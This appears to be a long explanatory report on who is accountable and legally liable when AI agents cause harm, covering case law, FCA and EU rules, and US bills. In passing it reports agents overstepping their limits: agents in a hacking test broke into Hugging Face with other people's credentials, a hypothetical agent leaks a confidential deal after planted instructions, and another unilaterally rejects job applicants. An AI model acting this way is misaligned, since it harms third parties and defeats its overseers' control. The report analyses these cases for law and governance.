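The bank employees worked with arbiters, automated systems that approved or refused loans, and told customers the decisions. One said that customers don't ask the system why it refused them, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer". Another could offer little more than an apology after the system approved one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other. Two branch managers thought that bankruptcies that followed a medical problem or a natural disaster deserved different treatment, but the system gave them little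 opportunity to add this context or change the result.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved partly or fully to the AI. The study shows that some workers are in this position, but not how many. The participants in each role came almost entirely from one industry, so the bankers' problems may have more to do with banking than with being an arbiter. The researchers didn't interview the executives who chose the systems, and those executives might have described the workers' powers differently. The systems were used for underwriting, scheduling and clinical work, and none were AI agents built on language models.

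Agents could make the problem worse. A loan system makes one type of decision, so its employees gradually learn what it tends to refuse. An agent may take an unfamiliar path each time, so whoever has to explain its decision can rely less on experience. But a good trace could help by giving the bankers information they don't have now, such as the document that led to a refusal.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a larger project that found a similar pattern. Over several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found that organisations expected workers to defend AI-generated decisions the workers hadn't made. If workers stopped learning anything from their listeners, having to justify the decisions often pushed them towards simply agreeing with the AI.

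### Name a person or govern the system?

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 21 of the 29 who responded (72%) agreed or strongly agreed, five disagreed and three were neutral.

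Many of those who agreed were worried that organisations would use an agent's autonomy as an excuse. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called the "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that helps organisations avoid blame. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore distinguished engineering autonomy from moral or legal autonomy, since an agent can choose its own steps without being able to answer for them.

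That distinction also explains some of the disagreement. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, and argued that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Marwala is right if "treats" means that engineers plan for an agent that will do things nobody chose, but the majority is right if it means that a company can point to the agent when a regulator asks who is responsible. Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the first kind of treatment. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management thought the approach was wrong for high-stakes decisions but might be fine elsewhere. Because the vote collected predictions about an ambiguous sentence, the reasons people gave are more informative than the percentage.

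The article recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, so that the developers, the deploying company and the people who defined the agent's task share responsibility. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming a person is much easier than setting up a system of shared responsibility, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first.

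The two recommendations can work together only if the company specifies what the named person is accountable for. Nobody can consider each of 10,000 actions a day, but an owner can be accountable for setting the limits, assigning enough reviewers and acting on warnings. If the developer's model had an undisclosed fault, or an executive refused to pay for a second reviewer, the owner should be able to show this from the record, and the developer or executive then has to answer for it.

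### When ownership works

Defenders of named ownership can accept this and reply that the junior analyst was never really an owner. London Business School's *Who's in charge?* describes meaningful oversight as giving people the time, authority and understanding to stop an AI system. *Who should own AI?* (Smith, 2026), written for the research organisation Catalyst, draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders. It similarly concludes that effective governance depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into managers' authority, performance reviews and rights to decide.

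The radiologists in Lee and colleagues' study are some evidence for this reply. They remained accountable for the diagnosis, but it was their own decision, because they had the scan, the training to read it and the power to ignore the software. They still complained, mainly that the software didn't warn them when it might be unreliable.

The reporting agent's owner would need three things. The first is information: the trace, every alarm, and advance notice of any change to the agent. The second is time, which the company should free up by reducing the owner's other work. If the owner has 15 minutes a week for the agent and the alarms take five hours to read, the company has chosen to leave most of them unread. The third is the power to stop the agent, even if that makes the quarterly report late.

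That third condition is the hardest to meet. An owner may have an off switch and still hesitate to use it, because people will notice a late report but not a leak that was prevented. The company can change this by making stopping the default response to a serious alarm and requiring a written reason to continue. On 27 June, staff at OpenAI advised that the test didn't have to stop. If continuing had required a signed reason, the question might at least have reached someone with more authority.

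Stopping an agent is not always safe, as the earlier example of the half-finished trade shows. For some agents, the owner will need a way to bring the work to a safe state or have people take it over. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand if agents do all of it. If a department can no longer produce a quarterly report without its agent, the owner has much less freedom to switch the agent off.

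### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulation already makes named people responsible for particular areas of a firm. Under the Senior Managers Regime, senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent their firm from breaking the rules in the areas assigned to them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is one of the regulators that enforce the regime.

Unlike Singapore's framework, this is binding and names someone near the top of the firm who can change budgets, permissions and suppliers. That gives some protection against the moral crumple zone. If a bank's lending agent treats customers unfairly, the regulator can ask the executive responsible for lending what they did about it. Saying that a reviewer approved the decisions would be a weak defence, because the executive decided how many reviewers to hire. The standard is also realistic, because it requires a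 senior manager to have taken reasonable steps, not to have seen each decision or prevented every failure.

What counts as reasonable for an agent is much less clear. The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance, and published the Mills Review in July 2026. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondents wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. Mills agreed that this model remains robust when people work as an AI system's operators, collaborators or consultants, meaning that they direct the work, share it or give advice along the way.

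Two other arrangements cause more difficulty. An approver responds only when the agent asks, and an observer only watches. Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, a summary by a company that sells AI to financial firms, reports that these arrangements put the regime under pressure because firms will find it hard to prove that people have meaningful control. As with the reviewer with 500 requests, the firm has a named executive and a record of approvals, but the approvals are poor evidence that anyone was in control.

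Mills recommended clearer guidance instead of a new regime. Skadden reports that he wants the FCA to explain how senior managers' duties apply when several systems contribute to a decision. Firms would have to show good results through continuous monitoring, not a single test before launch. According to Aveni, the guidance should also cover the reasonable steps that senior managers must take as they delegate more to AI. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that Mills considers the existing rules broadly sound but thinks they may come under increasing strain as AI becomes more autonomous. The UK government was meanwhile making the regime more proportionate, but it promised in *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* to maintain strong standards of accountability.

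In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and its own testing programmes. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His complaint matters because lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

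The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the FCA as saying that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers even when a firm uses agents. An executive therefore can't pass the duty to the agent or its supplier.

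Until the FCA or a tribunal has judged a real case, a cautious senior manager can only prepare the evidence that a regulator would probably want. For a lending agent, that might include the reasons for its limits, the results of planted tests on its reviewers, the hours those reviewers had, and what the manager did after each serious alarm. A regulator could still decide that the bank shouldn't have let the agent make loans with so little human involvement.

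## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does?

A regulator can question an agent's named owner, but the client whose deal leaked has to sue somebody to get compensation. It can't sue the reporting agent, because software is not a legal person and so can't own money, owe a debt or be a defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. The client therefore has to sue a person or a company, and the possible legal claims differ mainly in what it must prove.

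### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It then tried to argue that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

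In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's defence amounted to treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Another page of the website gave the correct policy, but the tribunal found that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot conversation, which made the case much easier to prove.

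This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Both cases concern software that gives information. An agent that sends, buys or deletes things raises further problems, although blaming the software is unlikely to work any better as a defence.

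### Contracts that an agent makes

Suppose the reporting agent finds the competitors' prices behind a paywall and buys a $2,000 subscription. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The seller still has to show that the purchase is attributable to the company, which should be easy if the company gave the agent a payment card for such purposes.

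Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, an American law firm, expects it to depend on the authority the user delegated, whether the user's setup gave the seller reason to assume more authority, and what confirmations the workflow included. The firm also asks whether a user has agreed to a website's terms if only the agent "read" them, a question no court has settled.

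Contracts made by mistake are another difficulty. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two parties' programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the platform, had reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake B2C2 must have known about. Since programs know nothing, the court asked what the programmer had known or believed. It found no sign that the programmer had set out to exploit such a mistake, and it upheld the contracts. That approach works for a program that always does the same thing with the same input, but less well for a language model, because the people who built the reporting agent probably had no view about subscriptions.

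The client's best claim may be for breach of contract, because the company very likely promised to keep the deal confidential. If the promise was unconditional, the client has to prove only the promise, the disclosure and its own loss, regardless of whether the company entrusted the secret to a clerk, a server or an agent. If the company promised only to take reasonable care, the client has to show carelessness, which is also the main issue in a negligence claim.

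### Employers, agents and Workday

An employer is ordinarily liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. An AI agent is not like an employee in this respect, because the employer's liability derives from the employee's, and an AI agent has no liability of its own. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

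The client could still use this route if the manager or the IT employee who granted the email permission was careless. The company is then liable for that employee's carelessness in the usual way.

*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law to a supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, was rejected every time, and sued Workday for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had given Workday part of their traditional job of choosing whom to reject. This theory would not cover a spreadsheet supplier. In May 2025 the judge also allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

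PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the case an early preview of direct liability for vendors, which is about right, although some commentary treats that liability as an established rule. Neither ruling decided that Workday's software discriminates, and the "agent" in the case is Workday itself, not its software. If courts accept Mobley's theory, a system provider whose agent screens applicants could be liable alongside the employer. The theory wouldn't obviously help the client of the leaked report, because it depends on anti-discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents.

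### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the client has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a kind that was foreseeable. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison, which goes back to a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the probability of harm, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that holding outside emails for ten minutes while a slower check runs would cost the company $5,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a serious $1,000,000 leak from 3% to 1%. The precaution would save an expected $20,000 a year, so omitting it looks careless. Courts rarely have figures like these, and both sides would dispute each one.

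The client needs to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the company usually has a weak defence if it argues that nobody could have predicted this particular run. By 2026 anyone who connected an agent to both confidential files and the open web could have read about planted instructions. *Position: AI Agents & Liability* proposes using research to establish what was foreseeable. It links three properties of AI systems (autonomy, complexity and adaptability) to harms that a developer should foresee and to reasonable steps against them. Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, warns that the standard will change, and that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once the industry's practices settle.

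The client's bigger problem is that its loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to property. Many courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for such a loss, especially to somebody with no connection to the defendant. The client is connected to the company by their contract, but it probably has no connection to the system provider or the model's developer.

Good records can help either side in a lawsuit. A trace might show that the company checked an email properly, or that nobody responded to an alarm. A cynical company could conclude that recording less is safer. American courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence after it begins to expect a lawsuit, but that rule does little when the company never created the log.

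### Defective products

A product liability claim concerns the product's condition, and sometimes also the maker's conduct. In the United States, the client would typically have to show that the agent was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings. The client could point to a safer available design, such as one that tracks whether the agent has opened a restricted file. According to PYMNTS, Florida's attorney general has used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

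American product law developed around physical goods, and courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would settle this for AI systems by classifying them as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes its duty of reasonable care for developers, so liability under the bill would still depend partly on how the developer behaved. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates the system, and a developer can also be a deployer.

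Applied to the leaked report, the routes compare roughly as follows:

| Route | What the client must prove | Most likely defendant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise of confidentiality, the disclosure, the loss | The company | The contract may cap damages or require only reasonable care |
| Employer's liability | A careless employee, acting in the course of the job | The company | The agent's own "mistake" doesn't count |
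| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation, foreseeable loss | The company, perhaps the system provider | Financial loss only |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the loss | The system provider or the developer | Software may not count, and nor may financial loss |

### California's ban on one excuse

California has put the principle of the Air Canada case into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

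The statute removes a defence but doesn't create a claim, so the client still has to prove negligence or a breach of contract. A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. If the client sued in California, the company couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the deal had already leaked through a newspaper, or that the system provider had left out a check it had promised.

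Srinivasan (2026), writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, also faults the statute for assuming a straightforward chain of developer, deployer and user, one or more of whom are liable. A court can choose among them only if someone can reconstruct what happened, so Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before harms force courts to improvise. This seems right, because a client harmed by a breach of the information barrier between two agents would need both agents' records even to decide whom to sue.

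### Permission from the user, but not from the website

The most important American ruling on agents in 2026 so far concerns access rather than compensation. Perplexity AI's shopping agent logged into users' Amazon accounts, at their request, to browse and buy. Amazon argued that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In March a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. It found that the users' permission wasn't enough because Amazon had not authorised the agent. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

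If the ruling stands, a principal can't always authorise its agent to do what the principal may do personally. Suppose the manager has a customer login to a competitor's website and lets the reporting agent use it to collect prices. The manager is allowed to look at those prices, but the competitor might be able to keep the agent out. Frankfurt Kurnit worries that platforms could exclude agents to limit consumers' choice and protect their own advertising revenue. The concern is fair, but a website also has a legitimate interest in knowing what is logging in, particularly after the agents in the Hugging Face break-in used other people's credentials.

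The same hacking law is hard to apply when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports legal experts' view that the law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent that acts on its own. Perplexity intended its agent to log in to Amazon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face.

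### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make product claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. When judging this, a court considers how the product's ability to learn after release affects its safety.

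The maker of a defective component is also liable, so if an agent harms someone because its language model was defective, the victim may be able to claim full compensation from either the system provider or the model's developer. The deployer doesn't normally count as a manufacturer unless it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it. The directive doesn't cover free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

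Two sets of rules deal with the problem that the manufacturer has the evidence. Article 9 covers disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. Article 10 covers presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

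- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose
- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries, it can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A provider could hardly use this defence for an agent's vulnerability to planted instructions, which is already known.

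These rules partly remove the incentive for a company to record less in order to avoid liability. Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has, so the company can't be made to disclose a trace that doesn't exist. But the missing trace makes the case harder for the claimant to prove, which makes the last presumption easier to invoke. A provider with a full trace can at least try to rebut that presumption.

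The directive would not help the client whose report was leaked, because it does not cover disclosure of confidential information. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data for professional use are excluded. Lemkin's production database served a business, so it would presumably have been excluded even if the incident had happened in Europe under the new rules. If a household agent deleted the only copies of a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them.

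The directive also takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the old law. Anyone with a claim needs to check the national statute and when the product reached the market.

### The AI Liability Directive that never arrived

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of what the first leaves out. It applied to fault-based claims, where the defendant might well be a deployer. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so fault-based claims still depend on the national rules of the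 27 member states.

The agent incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. In the discussion *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses not fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology work, maintains that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

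They are partly talking about different things. The AI Act lets authorities demand information and impose fines, and it may prevent some harm, but it doesn't give a company the right to claim its costs when an agent damages its servers. Even if the Commission enforced the act strictly, Hugging Face would need another legal basis to recover its money.

### Logs and human oversight under the AI Act

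The AI Act does help to determine whether there will be any evidence. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, lists software for sorting job applications and for credit scoring among them. A company that sells or deploys an agent for such work has several duties:

- Article 12: the system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation.
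- Article 19: the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26: the deployer must do the same with the logs under its control. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 14: the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They have to be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

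The six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the time an injured person has to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, that is normally three years after discovering the damage, the defect and the manufacturer, up to a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. If a rejected applicant learns about a defect in the eighth month, the provider and deployer may both have lawfully deleted the logs. A company that expects to have to defend itself therefore has reason to keep them longer, subject to privacy law.

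It is also unclear how much detail the logs need. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on one of the Commission's discussion sites, argues that an agent's deployer needs evidence for each action. Its example is an agent that steals data through permitted calls to read, export and delete it. The post therefore calls for a hash-chained log that records a decision to permit, review or deny every consequential action, with a reason and a measure of uncertainty.

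A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more fundamental question is why anybody gave one agent all three permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara answered that nobody outside the company can test its reasons for granting them without seeing what the agent did with the permissions. Both points are good and compatible. But the post reads too much into the act. Article 14 mostly concerns how providers design systems, and nothing in its wording prescribes a decision for each action. The post also promotes an open-source tool, Vaara, that produces this kind of evidence.

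Technical standards would normally settle such details, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The delay is one reason the EU amended the act in 2026. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because the EU gained time without fixing demands that Raposo considers excessive.

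The postponement also affects compensation claims. A product that breaks mandatory safety requirements is presumed defective, but until December 2027, someone harmed by a hiring or credit agent can't use this presumption by citing a breach of Article 12 or 14, because neither binds the provider before then.

### Rules for systems with a purpose

All of these duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the act defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition suits a program that scores loan applications, but it is harder to apply to the reporting agent, which is meant to do whatever office work a manager types in.

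As described, the reporting agent isn't high-risk, because preparing a sales report is not on the list. None of the logging or oversight duties above would have applied to the leak, even if the act had been in full force.

Suppose a manager tells the same agent to rank 60 job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company would then need a risk management system and technical documentation for an agent it bought off the shelf. This result is defensible if the provider's instructions forbid use in hiring, because the company was warned. It is still odd that a single instruction from a manager can give a customer the legal duties of a provider, probably without anyone at the company noticing.

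Responsibility is harder to assign when the manager never asks the agent to score applicants. Suppose the manager asks it to "sort out the backlog for the Leeds vacancy", and the agent decides to score the applicants and write rejections to the bottom 40. The provider didn't intend this use, and the manager didn't clearly choose it. Srinivasan cites an analysis that found gaps in how the act divides responsibility between providers and deployers when an agent behaves at runtime in ways nobody considered in the original design.

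The size of this gap depends on how regulators interpret "intended". They could reasonably hold that a provider who advertises an agent for any office task intends it for every common office task, including hiring, unless the provider takes real steps to prevent that use. Ruling out hiring in the manual would not be enough, and the provider would have to make the agent refuse such work or hand it over to a person. This reading would place the duty on the company best able to build the restriction. It would also make nearly every general agent high-risk, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted.

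### Why the deployer usually pays

In practice, the client will bring its claim over the leak against the company that deployed the agent, because that company has the contract with the client and its name is on the email. How much the company can recover from others depends on its other contracts. Suppose the client loses $1,000,000 and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the system provider and 10% to the model's developer. The provider's contract caps its liability at $50,000, and the developer's terms, which the company also accepted, exclude liability altogether. The company can recover only $50,000 and bears the other $950,000, although it was only 60% at fault.

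Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such clauses don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by whoever designed or controlled the agent. So the client might sue the provider directly if it can find a legal basis. *Mobley* is a similar attempt.

There is still a reasonable case for leaving most liability with deployers. The company chose the task, granted the permissions and knew which file was confidential, while the developer knew none of this. If developers had to pay for every customer's leak, they would charge careful customers for the leaks of careless ones, or restrict the model for everyone. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could not monitor how the models are used or collect a fee to cover the risk. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the question of who should pay when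 a business builds an agent on an open model in somebody else's cloud and it harms a third company. Holding deployers liable at least gives a simple answer, which is that the business that built and deployed the agent should pay.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional legal principles. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch finds distinctive problems only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and concludes that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul.

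US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). Professionals who use the models, such as doctors and lawyers, would remain responsible for their own advice. This arrangement is attractive when a trained professional stands between the model and the person harmed, but there is often no such professional when an agent acts by itself.

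### Harm to strangers

The argument for holding deployers responsible is weakest when an agent harms someone who never dealt with any of the companies. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also wants AI companies to be held responsible for their systems' behavior. In remarks reported by Stanciuc, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that nobody might be liable for it under existing law.

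If a security company's employee breaks into a stranger's servers to do well in a test, the employee has committed a wrong, and the company may have to compensate the stranger even if it was not at fault. If the company's AI agent does the same, there is no employee's wrong for which the company could be liable. The stranger must show that a person was careless, for example in building the agent's sandbox. If the company took every reasonable precaution, the stranger bears the loss. California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, doesn't change this, because the company would argue that it was careful.

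In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI made the models, built the agents and ran them, so there is little to dispute between developer and deployer. The important question is whether a victim has to prove carelessness.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The economic argument for this rule is that it makes companies consider how much of a risky activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. For example, if a laboratory plans hacking tests worth $1.5 million to it, the tests might still cause an expected $2 million of damage to strangers despite every reasonable precaution. The laboratory would go ahead under a negligence rule, because it wouldn't have to pay for harm it couldn't reasonably prevent, but it would cancel the tests under strict liability. Cancelling them would leave the laboratory and the strangers better off by an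 expected $500,000 in total.

The answer can change if the tests also benefit the public. If fixing the flaws they uncover is worth another $1 million to the public, the tests are worth $2.5 million in total and should go ahead. But a laboratory that pays for all the damage and collects only its own $1.5 million will still cancel them. Herbosch's category of systems that benefit third parties is relevant here. A government could address the problem by paying for useful tests, which seems fairer than leaving the victims of a break-in to subsidise them.

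### What the US Congress is considering

Developer liability was among the most controversial parts of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The state bills that followed focused on transparency, but American legislators returned to liability after the summer of 2026.

The Trump administration wants developers to be liable but sees no need for a new statute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. If Weil is right about the gap, existing law wouldn't always make the creators liable, so relying on it would undermine the administration's own goal.

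Several proposals still base liability on some form of fault. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March draft that would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a second Senate draft also included a duty of care but would have overridden state AI laws.

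Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill that would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Hawley called for new rules at a hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

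In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, it would be easy to prove that the company knew of the agent's ability, since the tests were designed to measure it. The parties would dispute what counts as "reasonable". The bill thus closes the hacking law's gap on intent but leaves the gap for companies that were careful. It also wouldn't help the client in the leaked-report case, because the agent didn't hack anything.

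Two proposals would hold developers liable even when they are not at fault. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would apply even to developers that took reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

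Liability is a small part of the SAFE AI Act. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), stresses civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The Act would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

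The word "unintended" will need a careful definition. The client of the leaked report is a third party, and neither the developer nor the manager intended the email, so a broad definition would make the developer pay for a leak that the company could have prevented by changing one permission. A narrow definition would cover only agents that escape their operator's control, as in the Hugging Face case, which fits the argument about strangers much better. A court could also let a developer that has paid the victim recover a share from a careless deployer. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

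### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center approach legal responsibility for AI through medieval English animal law. Their scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
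|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed. Largely tolerated |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients. Closer regulation, and the owner is liable | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents without meaningful oversight |

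Liability for harm done by animals works only when the animals have owners. Wolves had none, and under the old law people eliminated them. Similarly, a court can order a hospital to pay damages, but nobody can collect from a self-sustaining network of agents. For agents without owners, a legal system has to rely on prevention, or on making somebody responsible before they escape control.

Some cases are hard to classify. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI is identifiable, very well funded, and admits that the agents were its own. They were more like a dangerous dog that got over the fence, and the law has long dealt with an owner's liability for that. The reporting agent is also hard to classify because it seems harmless, like a Pomeranian, until it can both read deal files and email strangers.

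### A statute that names the responsible company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts liability from the person in the car to a manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. The policy organisation interface suggests the Act as a parallel for AI agents.

The act separates penalties from compensation. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it, and a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. That company must have good repute and enough money, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorisation. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

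An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The victim claims from the car's insurer, which pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This leaves the insurer, rather than an injured pedestrian, to work out whether the camera, the software or an update caused the crash, and the insurer has the staff and money to demand the records.

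Much of this would suit agents that do one regulated thing, such as making payments. A named company could vouch for the agent, and compulsory insurance could pay victims before anyone has worked out which supplier is liable. It would suit the reporting agent less well, because an insurer would struggle to price a risk that changes with every instruction and permission, and a court would have no standard for "office work" comparable to the careful and competent human driver against which it can judge a self-driving car.

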